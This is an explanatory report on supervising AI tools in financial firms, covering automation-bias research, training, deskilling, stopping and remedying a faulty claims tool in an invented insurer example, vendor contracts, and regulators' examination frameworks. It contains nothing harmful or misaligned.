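In Britain, the FCA requires firms to employ people with the skills, knowledge and expertise they need for their responsibilities, but there is no separate duty on AI training. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in 2019 that they need sufficient expertise in AI and that boards and senior managers are accountable for its results. Singapore's monetary authority proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover staff capability and board oversight at all financial institutions, including insurers.

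Published accounts of training programmes give more detail on content than on results. Bundesnetzagentur suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the firm's own tools, and finally training for each role. The European AI Office keeps a list of organisations' self-reported AI literacy practices. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which qualifies actuaries in property insurance, has added a predictive analytics requirement with a project and an exam. The society presents it as preparation for modelling work, but actuaries who can build models well may still need practice at spotting faulty outputs.

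### What training achieves

Most of the useful evidence comes from medicine and laboratory simulations of technical work, and some of it is discouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

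The physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases without them, scores in the affected cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also trained everyone first. But 20 hours of training still left a good deal of automation bias, so an insurer that gives its handlers a one-hour webinar should not expect to do better.

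Warnings seem to prevent some errors and not others. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught people about automation bias before giving them simulated flight tasks. The training made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automated system, but no better at noticing problems the system failed to report. The equivalent errors in a claims office would be accepting a tool's low estimate and overlooking a damaged room that the tool never mentioned. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment followed the biased model as readily as the fair one, even though they had also received a warning.

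Teaching people to use AI fluently may make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a 2023 field experiment with Boston Consulting Group consultants in its comparison of such studies. On a task designed to be beyond the AI's abilities, about 84% of consultants working alone reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with AI and about 60% of those who had AI and a short introduction to prompting it. Perhaps the introduction made consultants more confident in the AI, or better at getting persuasive answers from it.

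There is better evidence for having staff practise on a tool's failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice, although the training did not eliminate incomplete checking. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise.

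Feedback helps too, at least in visual searches. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and every decision received feedback. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The practice apparently made people readier to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so it may also produce more false alarms. An insurer could copy the method by giving staff 30 minutes of practice files a week, with a real past mistake in half of the files. It should keep these sessions separate from the planted test cases, which have to stay rare.

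Knowing the subject may help reviewers resist AI errors more than knowing about AI does. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and participants recruited online judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5% of the time. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback reduced radiography students' accuracy by 9.6%, but qualified radiographers' by only 4.3%. Both gaps are too small for an insurer to rely on experience alone.

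Experience also takes a long time to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in Dratsch's study, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of the images correctly when the AI was wrong, little better than beginners. The radiologists had first seen ten cases in a row in which the AI was right. A claims handler whose new tool works well for a month could come to trust it in the same way.

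People also defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Training should therefore teach staff quick ways to check each kind of output, such as finding the policy page that lists the exceptions or the photograph that shows the pipe.

An insurer should measure gains in knowledge and gains in catch rate separately. If the average quiz score rises from 55% to 90% but the catch rate only rises from 60% to 61%, the handlers have learned about AI but still miss nearly as many mistakes as before. Their confidence can't replace either measure. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' accuracy was 62.5% when the tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy.

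Even that one-point gain in catch rate could be worth the time. Giving each of the invented insurer's 14 handlers 20 extra hours of training would take 280 hours, enough for 1,120 reviews, and cost about $13,400 at the earlier rate of $12 per 15 minutes. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point would correct 40 more of the 4,000 mistakes in the queue, worth $24,000 at $600 each. The training would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate by about 0.6 points for a year.

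However, the insurer would struggle to detect such a small gain. To have a good chance of detecting even a rise from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted mistakes for trained handlers and another 350 for a comparison group still waiting for the course. A firm of this size should therefore favour methods that have worked elsewhere, which means spending most of the 20 hours on real past errors with immediate feedback and very little on the history of AI.

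### Losing skills after the tool arrives

Training may also have to restore skills that employees lose by using the tool. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

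The study was observational, so the later patients may have been different or the doctors busier. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' detection rate kept falling or recovered. The comparison with office work is even weaker, because an endoscopist has to notice a small growth in a moving picture, while a claims handler can read an invoice twice. The ability to spot growths might fade much faster than knowledge of a policy's exclusions.

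Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for underwriters or claims adjusters. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes the closest office example, an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that its accountants had lost much of the skill to do the work themselves. The case study covers only one firm and doesn't measure an error rate, but accounting resembles claims handling more closely than endoscopy does.

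Some evidence suggests that AI can teach skills instead. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI. Agents who had used the system remained more productive during outages, when they had no suggestions, which implies that they had learned from it. However, the study measured how efficiently agents resolved customers' problems, not whether they caught wrong suggestions, so customer service staff might well become faster without becoming better at supervising a chatbot.

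Regular work without the tool is a sensible precaution, although the evidence is thin. The invented insurer could have its handlers decide one claim in ten before they see the tool's answer, as suggested earlier to counter automation bias. This would also keep them in practice. If it takes 10 extra minutes on each of 8,000 claims, it would add about 1,330 hours of work a year, nearly a full-time employee's hours, and cost about $64,000. Choosing the claims at random would also give the insurer independent decisions to compare with the tool's.

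The practice would matter most during an outage, when handlers would have to take over the tool's claims. A handler who had not priced a ruined floor from scratch for two years would be slow when the queue was longest. The insurer should also give handlers a similar set of files to assess without the tool each year and compare the results, because a decline in their skills would otherwise go unnoticed while the tool was working.

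### How juniors learn when the tool takes the simple cases

New claims handlers used to start with simple burst-pipe claims and learn from dozens of them what a normal invoice looks like. At the invented insurer, the tool now pays most of those claims and refers the doubtful ones to staff, so a recruit may see a disputed invoice before an ordinary one.

Beginners often gain the most from the tool, so it is tempting to let a recruit rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a medical review, reports that less experienced operators gain the most, but recommends training that maintains their core skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that AI support can improve trainees' immediate results while discouraging them from forming their own hypotheses. A junior's good results in the first few months may therefore mostly reflect the quality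 of the tool, and a manager can find out only by testing the junior without it.

The insurer could start each recruit on 200 simple claims that the tool has already paid, with the tool's answer hidden. At half an hour each, these would take the recruit 100 hours, and a senior handler would need perhaps 25 hours to review the results. No customer would wait longer, and the recruit would learn the right answer within a day. The claims should be ones whose payments assessors have checked, because a recruit who trained on unchecked claims would learn the tool's mistakes.

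Recruits can't learn from closed files how to question a plumber or calm an upset householder, so they also need some simple live claims. The insurer could take these out of the automatic stream and assign them to recruits under a senior handler's supervision. Customers whose claims go to recruits would wait somewhat longer for their money, so claims from people in urgent need should stay with the tool or go to an experienced handler.

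The larger difficulty is that a more automated insurer needs fewer handlers and may stop hiring beginners. Suppose two of its 14 handlers leave each year and a recruit needs five years to become good enough to settle disputes between assessors or judge planted test cases. If the insurer stops recruiting, it saves money immediately and notices little at first, but after five years it has only four handlers left and has trained nobody to replace the others. It could hire experienced people from competitors if they had kept training beginners. A safer plan is to work out how many experts it will need in five years and hire enough juniors now, even if the tool could do most of their first year's work.

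## Stopping a faulty tool and correcting past decisions

The invented insurer's claims tool takes repair prices from a file that an outside company supplies. Suppose that on 1 March the company sends a new file that accidentally omits the cost of drying wet walls and floors. The insurer has not touched the tool, but the tool now underpays many water damage claims by an average of $400, and the fault lasts six weeks. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

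The handlers could have raised the alarm within days. Together they review 320 claims a day and add the missing drying cost to about 24 of them. But each handler makes only one or two of these corrections a day, and nobody counts the reasons they record. The first signal comes in mid-April, when assessors finish checking March's random sample and find more than 60 errors in 500 payments instead of the usual 4. Checking about 115 payments each week instead would have taken the same time and would probably have revealed the fault by mid-March.

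### Confirming the fault and stopping the tool

The claims manager first has to find out whether the errors are real. Two handlers can price 20 of the disputed claims by hand while an analyst runs the insurer's file of 500 closed claims through the tool. If only the water claims come out lower than in February, the price file is probably the cause. These checks should take less than a day, but the tool underpays another 60 households each day. The manager should therefore pause automatic payments for water damage as soon as the warning looks credible, and lift the pause if it turns out to be false.

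The insurer has to decide beforehand who may stop a tool. A manager whose bonus depends on fast payments has a reason to wait for more evidence, and a committee may not meet until the following week. Each tool needs a named person who can stop it without asking for approval, a deputy for nights and holidays, and a rule that nobody is penalized for a mistaken stop made in good faith. Restarting the tool should need approval from someone outside the claims team, because the claims manager will be under pressure to clear the queue.

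In minutes published in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compares planning for a shutdown with planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. The comparison is useful because firms rehearse disaster recovery, and a rehearsal may reveal that the manager authorized to stop the tool doesn't have the password. According to The Legal 500, version 7.0 of the NAIC's questionnaire directs regulators to consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision. An insurer could apply the same test to the person responsible for stopping the tool.

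The manager can choose among several ways of limiting the damage:

| Action | Extra claims for handlers each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the confidence a claim needs for automatic payment | Depends on the new threshold | Misses this fault, because a wrong price does not lower the tool's confidence |
| Stop automatic payments for water damage | 144 | Fails if the fault also affects other claims |
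| Return to February's price file | None | Works only if the insurer kept the file and the tool still accepts it |
| Stop the tool completely | 480 | Delays every customer if handlers cannot keep up |

Returning to February's file is the best choice here, once the analyst has tested it on the closed claims. Its prices may be slightly out of date, but they include drying. If the tool were an AI agent, the insurer would also have to revoke its permissions and cancel any pending payments.

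Stopping the tool completely would be much harder. Handling 480 claims a day at 15 minutes each takes 120 hours, the work of about 21 people on top of the present 14. Without the extra people, a stop of ten working days would leave 4,800 claims waiting, and even with a fifteenth handler the team would need 300 working days to clear them. A plan to return to manual work fails if the people who could do it have left or have not priced a floor for years. The insurer can arrange in advance to borrow outside adjusters. When the fault is underpayment, it can also keep paying the tool's figure as a first instalment and tell customers that more may follow.

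### Finding the households

Version 4 of the tool ran before, during and after the fault, so the version number does not identify the affected claims. The decision records must also show which price file the tool used. An analyst can then select every water claim decided with the March file and recalculate it with correct prices, using the information available at the time of the original decision.

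| | Paid automatically | Decided by handlers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the six weeks | 14,400 | 9,600 | 24,000 |
| Water damage claims | 4,320 | 2,880 | 7,200 |
| Drying cost missing from the tool's figure | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Corrected by a handler at the time | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Households underpaid | 1,800 | 480 | 2,280 |

An insurer might leave out the handlers' claims because a person had approved them, and 480 households would then get nothing.

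The search may also have missed some households, so assessors check a random 400 of the 16,800 claims it did not select. They find two with the same fault. Both claims were for kitchen fires and were recorded as fire damage, but the fire brigade's hoses had also soaked the walls. Two in 400 suggests about 84 missed households, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 300.

The analyst therefore recalculates all 800 fire claims from the period and finds 90 more underpayments. Assessors then check a new random sample of 1,000 from the remaining 16,000 claims and find none. By the rule of three, the fault could still affect up to about 0.3% of those claims, or 48 households. The two samples take 350 hours and cost $16,800, far less than the $948,000 that the insurer now owes to 2,370 households.

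### Repaying them

The insurer should pay the difference with interest, without waiting for anyone to apply. At the 5% complaint rate assumed earlier, a scheme that relied on complaints would reach only about 120 of the 2,370.

The letter should give the original and corrected sums, explain the mistake in a sentence or two, and name a person to call. It should also ask whether the household skipped drying the house because the payment was too small. Those homes may now have mould behind the plaster, which $400 would not pay to repair, so a handler should reopen their claims.

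Corrections can cause new harm in other systems. Adding $400 to a household's claims record might raise its premium at the next renewal, so the insurer should check that the customer does not end up paying for the insurer's mistake. The insurer also has to correct the figures it will use to retrain the tool, or the next version may leave out drying too.

### Wells Fargo's loan modification software

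The first count of people affected by a faulty tool can fall far short, as it did at the American bank Wells Fargo. In August 2018 the bank disclosed an error in software that helped decide which struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for easier terms. The software overstated the lawyers' fees for foreclosure, which made some borrowers appear ineligible. The error affected accounts from April 2010 until the bank corrected it in October 2015.

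Wells Fargo first estimated that it had wrongly denied a loan modification to about 625 customers or failed to offer them one. It had foreclosed on about 400 of them, and it set aside $8 million for compensation. Three months later, after finding related errors that had continued until April 2018, it raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of modifications and had known of the problem for years before dealing with it. The bureau's order included nearly $200 million in redress for mortgage accounts.

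This was a mistake in ordinary arithmetic, and nothing suggests that the software used AI. But a lender using AI would face the same difficulties. The first search covered only one known error and not related ones. Compensation also came too late for families who had already lost their homes, so a tool that can trigger a foreclosure or block surgery needs to be stopped much faster than one that underpays a flooring claim.

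### Telling the regulator

Most incident-reporting rules deal with hacking and system failures, so they may not cover a tool that runs smoothly but produces wrong answers. The NAIC's model law on data security, which many states have adopted, requires insurers to report cybersecurity events such as unauthorised access to their systems. A supplier's accidental error in a price file would probably not count. Mondaq reports that the NAIC has proposed a single portal for these reports. The portal was not yet operational in August 2026, and regulators wanted a further security review after the NAIC had a cybersecurity incident.

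The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has covered banks and insurers since January 2025. A firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The faulty price file may not qualify, because the Act concerns events that compromise the security of a firm's systems. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to a home claims tool. British rules are broader in one respect, because a firm must tell the FCA immediately about a matter that could both prevent it from serving customers adequately and seriously harm them, whatever the technical cause.

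Even where no rule clearly applies, an insurer that owes money to 2,370 households would be wise to tell its regulator before it sends the letters. It should label the early figures as provisional, since Wells Fargo's count kept rising. The NAIC asks in version 5.0 of the questionnaire how insurers find and resolve errors in tools that directly affect consumers, so an examiner may well request the history of the error later.

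### Contract rights over a vendor's changes

The insurer could have caught the mistake on 1 March if it had known that the new file was different and had run its 500 closed claims before using it. To do this reliably, it needs several rights in its contract with the supplier:

- **Notice:** a warning before any change to the model, its data or its settings, and an immediate warning if another customer finds a fault;
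- **Testing:** time to try the new version on its own claims, with the old version still available for perhaps 90 days;
- **Audit:** access to the vendor's logs and test results, for the insurer and its regulator;
- **Exit:** a copy of its data and decision records in a usable form, and continued service while it moves to another supplier.

Warnings about faults found by other customers matter because many insurers may depend on the same vendor. Each would see only its own odd results, as Imsirovic of AM Best pointed out to the NAIC's working group. Imsirovic also acknowledged that testing rights and notice of updates can be hard to obtain. An insurer without them can still run the same few test claims through the tool every morning and compare the results, which would reveal an unannounced change within a day.

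National Law Review's *T-PASC Launches to Develop Common Standards for Bank Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes a new industry body through which banks would share assessments of technology providers. It plans to assess each provider once for many banks, and again after a material change in the provider's business or operations. This could help small lenders, but a shared assessment cannot show how a tool performs on one lender's applicants. In September 2026, federal bank regulators proposed non-binding guidance that covers contracts, monitoring and termination.

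### The NAIC's vendor framework

State regulators want more direct access to vendors. NAIC's draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), released in December, covered claims, marketing and fraud detection as well as pricing and underwriting. By March 2026, the working group had agreed to start with a registry and cover pricing and underwriting first, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

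The narrower draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (8 July 2026), covers only property and casualty insurance, which includes home and motor cover. Vendors would register voluntarily. Registered vendors would report material changes, and each year a senior leader would have to attest that the vendor's controls work and that its products comply with state law. If a vendor withheld information a regulator requested, the regulator could bar insurers from using its product.

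At the August meeting, critics questioned whether the registry was truly voluntary. The working group planned further revisions and hoped to present the framework in November. The draft would not cover the faulty price file because the insurer uses that file for claims. Mondaq reports that claims may be covered in a later phase. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* notes that examiners might still reach such vendors indirectly by questioning insurers.

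### How much vendors should disclose

Vendors have some good reasons for wanting limits. Gyger and Bayerle (2026) commented on the December draft on behalf of American life insurers in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*. They warned that compulsory registration could drive vendors out of the insurance market, and added that small insurers have the least leverage to make vendors register. Insurance Services Office, which sells data and models to insurers, wrote in a letter published with theirs that a public filing could expose intellectual property it had spent heavily to develop. Confidentiality laws also differ between states, so competitors may be able to see a document in one state even if it is confidential in another.

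Microsoft instead objected that the maker of a general-purpose model does not know which customers are insurers or what they use the model for. It also wanted to withhold full training datasets and model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), because releasing them could help attackers without improving oversight much.

These arguments are convincing against publishing a model's inner workings, but much weaker against giving notice of changes and allowing testing. A supplier can announce that its price file has changed without revealing how it collects prices, and an insurer can run 500 claims through a model without seeing its weights. Microsoft itself supports audit rights and says it already grants them to financial firms.

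It is hard to define which model changes should require notice. The Committee of Annuity Insurers, in another of the letters, pointed out that the industry has no accepted standard for a "material change" to a model. Sam Kloese, who works on the NAIC's model reviews, asked whether the term includes a "refresh", in which a vendor updates a model with new data but keeps the same variables. Some vendors are unsure whether they must file these. In its own contracts, an insurer is safest requiring notice of every change and deciding for itself which ones matter.

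### Testing again before the restart

Validation, meaning testing by people who did not build the tool, has to happen again after certain events. Imsirovic recommended choosing these triggers in advance, which makes it harder for a busy team to decide that this particular change is too small to test. The invented insurer might use these:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or outside data file | Results on the 500 closed claims |
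| New product, region or sales channel | Error rate for the new customers |
| More computing power or wider permissions | Whether the tool stays within its limits |
| New policy wording | Claims that depend on the changed clause |
| Fewer handlers or less time per claim | Handlers' catch rate |
| Confirmed fault | Every type of claim the fault could have affected |

A routine price file does not need a month of validation. The insurer could accept it automatically if, when tested on the closed claims, it changes no claim type by more than 3%, and have a person investigate any larger change. That check would have stopped the March file, provided that the 500 claims included enough water damage claims.

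Before restarting the tool, the insurer also has to establish why the fault lasted six weeks. The supplier's omission explains the low payments, but the fault lasted because the insurer had accepted the file without testing it and had ignored 720 corrections by its own handlers. Someone should now count the reasons for handlers' corrections every week, or the next fault could last just as long, even with a better supplier.

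The validators then run the corrected file on the closed claims and on the 2,370 underpaid ones, and compare the results across customer groups. If these tests go well, the tool can resume paying a tenth of water claims, with handlers checking each payment before it goes out, and take on the rest over two or three weeks. The insurer should keep the incident open after the tool is back in use, until it has traced the households that moved away or never cashed their cheques.

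## Showing auditors and regulators that supervision works

An examiner who visits the invented insurer a year after the faulty price file will have seen none of the sampling, the planted cases or the repayments, so the insurer has to prove that they happened and worked. The proof is more convincing if some of it comes from people who do not run the tool.

### Who runs the tool, who checks it and who audits both

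Many financial firms divide this work into what auditors call the three lines. The people who use a tool manage its risks day to day, risk and validation staff check it independently, and internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. For the claims tool, the division might look like this:

| Group | Job | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Claims manager and handlers | Run the tool and review its output | Decision records, reasons for changes, and a log of every pause and restart |
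| Validators, risk and compliance staff | Test the tool and the handlers | Test reports, monthly error counts, catch rates and comparisons between groups of customers |
| Internal auditors | Check what the other two groups report | A report to the board on what failed, who must fix it and by when |

Internal auditors should repeat some of the work themselves. They could pick 60 denials at random and check that each record lists the documents the handler opened. Even if all 60 do, up to about 5% of all denial records could still have gaps, by the rule of three. Auditors could also compare the reported catch rate with the dated list of planted cases to see whether any misses were left out. If handlers caught 120 of 200 planted mistakes, dropping ten of the misses would raise the rate from 60% to 63%.

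A firm can have three separate groups on its organisation chart and still check its tools poorly. In their 2011 guidance on models, US bank regulators called good checking "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the tool on time has the wrong incentive, and one whose objections the claims manager can ignore has no influence. A firm with 14 claims handlers may not be able to afford a validation team, but it can pay an outside actuary to test the tool once a year and after major changes.

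Auditors should also compare what the tool does now with what the firm originally approved. In minutes that the NAIC published, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best describes how firms gradually get into trouble: a pilot works, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that the process around it is still not adequate for that wider use.

### A promise of review and evidence of review

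A careless insurer could have the same written policy as a careful one, such as "A qualified handler reviews every proposed denial." Imsirovic told the regulators that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. For monitoring, he would look for what the company did after an alarm, such as adjusting a threshold or adding human review. He considers a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

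Written evidence still seems scarce. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether insurers were starting to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that he had learned most of what he knew from conversations and had not seen much documentation, though AM Best has no official process for collecting it.

A single example proves only that a reviewer can change a result. An insurer whose handlers corrected five of 80,000 claims could present one of the five, and it would look as good as one from a much more careful firm. The examiner will learn more by choosing 30 denials at random and reading their records. If the handler never opened the photographs in 12 of them, the insurer's written supervision policy is weak evidence that its staff properly review claims.

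The records of the faulty price file are some of the best evidence the invented insurer has, though it may be tempted to leave them out. They show when the claims manager paused the payments, how the analyst found the households and when the households received the money. They also show that nobody had counted the 720 corrections made by the insurer's own handlers. If the insurer now counts the reasons for corrections every week, an examiner can see that monitoring led to action.

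### The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

State insurance regulators have drafted a common set of questions for such examinations. The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, consists of four optional questionnaires, called exhibits. It creates no new duties. Regulators use it under their existing powers to check the written AI programme that the NAIC's Model Bulletin tells insurers to have.

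Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their regulators met nearly every week. Some included the pilot's questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent insurers a separate questionnaire. The pilot covered property, life and health insurers, according to an article on Mondaq. Another Mondaq article advised insurers to treat a request to take part as an early examination, because their answers could influence what regulators looked at later.

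| Exhibit | What examiners request | What version 7.0 changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory | An insurer with an inventory by business function can first discuss whether that is enough |
| B | The AI programme, including the board's role, testing, vendors, training and complaints | The checklist accepts a contact or team in place of a detailed list of experts |
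| C | Details of high-risk models, such as version, limits, last test and any regulatory action over their use | Drops separate questions on AI agents and on testing for proxies |
| D | The sources and uses of data such as aerial images, criminal convictions and voice analysis | Covers only data used in high-risk models |

Examiners do not have to use all four exhibits. If the answers to Exhibit A show that an insurer uses little AI in claims, an examiner interested only in claims can stop there.

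Version 7.0, released in November 2026, also has new guidance on human review. The Legal 500 reports that examiners should consider:

- whether reviewers can really change a decision or pass it to someone more senior, and whether the records show them doing so;
- whether their background equips them to judge how well the tool performs;
- whether the firm has designed the review process well, and can prove that it works with measures such as override and escalation rates.

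Authority is the easiest of these to test, because an examiner can watch a handler change a settlement and see whether the software requires a manager's approval. The suggested measures are weaker evidence. An escalation rate, the share of cases that reviewers pass upwards, is as ambiguous as an override rate. The measures are only examples, though, so an insurer that has planted test cases should also report the share that reviewers caught, which is better evidence. An examiner should also check how much time reviewers have.

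It is unclear whether the NAIC has adopted version 7.0. The working group planned to present it for adoption at the national meeting in Dallas on 14 to 17 November. A Legal 500 article published on 18 November still described adoption as a plan, while Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) summarises the meeting's decisions and proposals on insurers' investments. An insurer should check the supplement's status with its state regulator before treating version 7.0 as final. Even without adoption, an examiner can already ask an insurer the same questions under existing law.

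### What insurers objected to

Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups were heavily criticising the project before the pilot started. Trade associations, vendors and AI governance consultants sent more than 20 comment letters in response to version 6.0 alone.

Insurers gained most on simple statistical models. They have used generalised linear models for decades, often in pricing formulas that they file with state regulators, and saw little point in describing them again. In version 6.0, examiners could leave these models out of Exhibits B to D. In version 7.0, examiners can exclude them entirely, along with rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the ground that rate filings already provide enough oversight. This is reasonable for pricing, but a generalised linear model that sorts claims for investigation would not normally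 appear in a rate filing. Examiners can still include such a model because regulators refused to make the exclusion automatic.

Regulators also made several changes to reduce the burden on insurers. They narrowed the exhibits and removed Exhibit A's field on materiality, the size above which a financial effect matters. They also dropped the question about proxies, which industry groups had opposed. That change is harder to defend because it gives examiners one less prompt to look for proxy discrimination, though the laws against unfair discrimination still apply and an examiner can still raise the subject.

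Insurers wanted the definition of an adverse effect on a consumer to cover only effects that break regulatory standards, because otherwise it could include a lawful price increase or refusal to renew a policy. Regulators rejected this limit, and they have the better case, since an examiner cannot know whether a refusal was lawful before looking at it. Regulators also kept the questions about unsanctioned AI and office assistants. At a December 2025 meeting, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026), they defended using one document to examine both insurers' finances and their treatment of customers. One regulator argued that the two risks cannot be separated, and another cited a lack of resources for maintaining two documents.

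Confidentiality is only partly settled. States generally protect examination papers by law, but that protection may not cover a questionnaire sent outside an examination, which is how some pilot states used the supplement. In version 5.0, NAIC promises confidentiality "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority" and tells regulators to cite the laws that apply, so the promise adds no protection where a state's law is weak. An insurer should find out which law will protect a vendor's test results before handing them over.

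Some commenters wanted formal rules on what counts as sufficient evidence. The working group refused and referred examiners to the NAIC's existing handbooks, which help them decide when to accept a company's description and when to verify it. This keeps the supplement shorter, but one examiner may accept a manager's description of human review while another demands the records of 50 claims.

### What other supervisors want to see

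Like the NAIC's supplement, the state bank supervisors' framework of September 2026 is a guide for examiners and creates no new requirements. It contains initial questions, a list of documents to request, examination procedures and sample uses of AI with their risks. According to The Legal 500, it calls for closer scrutiny of AI agents and tools from other companies. Alabama's banking department told its banks on 4 November that the depth of an examination will depend on the bank's size, complexity, risk and use of AI, according to National Law Review (2026).

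Federal bank regulators have taken a narrower approach. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's summary (2026), its principles cover assessing a model's risk, developing and using the model, validating and monitoring it, governance, and vendor products.

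The federal guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to its generative chatbot. The chatbot still needs supervision because consumer protection law applies to it and a state examiner may ask about it under the state framework. The Daily Record (2026) reports that federal authorities are expected to rely on broad principles for now, partly because AI is changing faster than they can write rules.

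British regulators also rely mostly on rules that are not specific to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, has model risk principles for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks must assess themselves against the principles every year and give a named senior manager overall responsibility. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires insurers and lenders that serve consumers to monitor the results customers get, and requires their boards to review those results at least once a year.

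Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply the same model risk guideline, E-23, to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly includes AI. Federally regulated firms will need an inventory of their models, a risk rating for each one, and controls from first proposal to retirement, including independent review.

| Supervisor | Firms covered | Evidence it emphasises |
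|---|---|---|
| US insurance regulators (NAIC supplement) | Insurers | Signs that reviewers can and do change results |
| US state bank supervisors | State-regulated banks and other financial firms | An account of each use of AI, including agents and vendors' tools |
| US federal bank agencies | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Validation and monitoring of models other than generative and agentic AI |
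| PRA (Britain) | Banks that use their own capital models | Annual self-assessment and a responsible senior manager |
| FCA (Britain) | Firms that serve consumers, including insurers | The results customers received |
| OSFI (Canada) | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Records covering each model's whole life |

Suppose a lender's model underestimates the income of self-employed applicants. A federal examiner would probably want to know whether the validators had tested the model on self-employed people. The FCA would be more interested in how many of them the lender wrongly refused and what it did for them afterwards. In Canada, the lender might have to show that its records included this weakness and the date of the last independent review. Records of underwriters overruling the model would not be enough to fully answer any of these questions.

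### An evidence file for the claims tool

The invented insurer can put its main evidence about the claims tool in a one-page file. Except for the entry on the tool's last stop, the file covers the 12 months from May, after the tool returned to full use. All the entries are invented.

| Entry | An examiner could verify | Rests on the insurer's word |
|---|---|---|
| **Use:** pays 120,000 claims alone and suggests settlements for 80,000 | Both counts, from the claims system | That no other team uses the tool's output |
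| **Independent tests:** validators ran 500 closed claims before each price file went into use | The dates, and the results by running the claims again | That nobody pressed the validators to approve a file |
| **Error rate:** 48 errors in 6,000 random automatic payments, or 0.8% | The rate, by drawing and assessing a new sample | Nothing, if the examiner draws the sample |
| **Catch rate:** 120 of 200 planted mistakes, or 60% | The dated list of cases and the handlers' decisions | That handlers could not tell which cases were tests |
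| **Override rate:** 3,160 of 80,000 reviews, or about 4% | The count, and whether a sample of the changes was right | That handlers properly considered the claims they left alone |
| **Authority:** handlers can change any settlement without approval | The software's permissions, by watching a handler use them | That managers do not discourage changes |
| **Qualifications:** all 14 handlers passed this year's exercise | The exercise, scores and dates | That handlers work as carefully on ordinary days |
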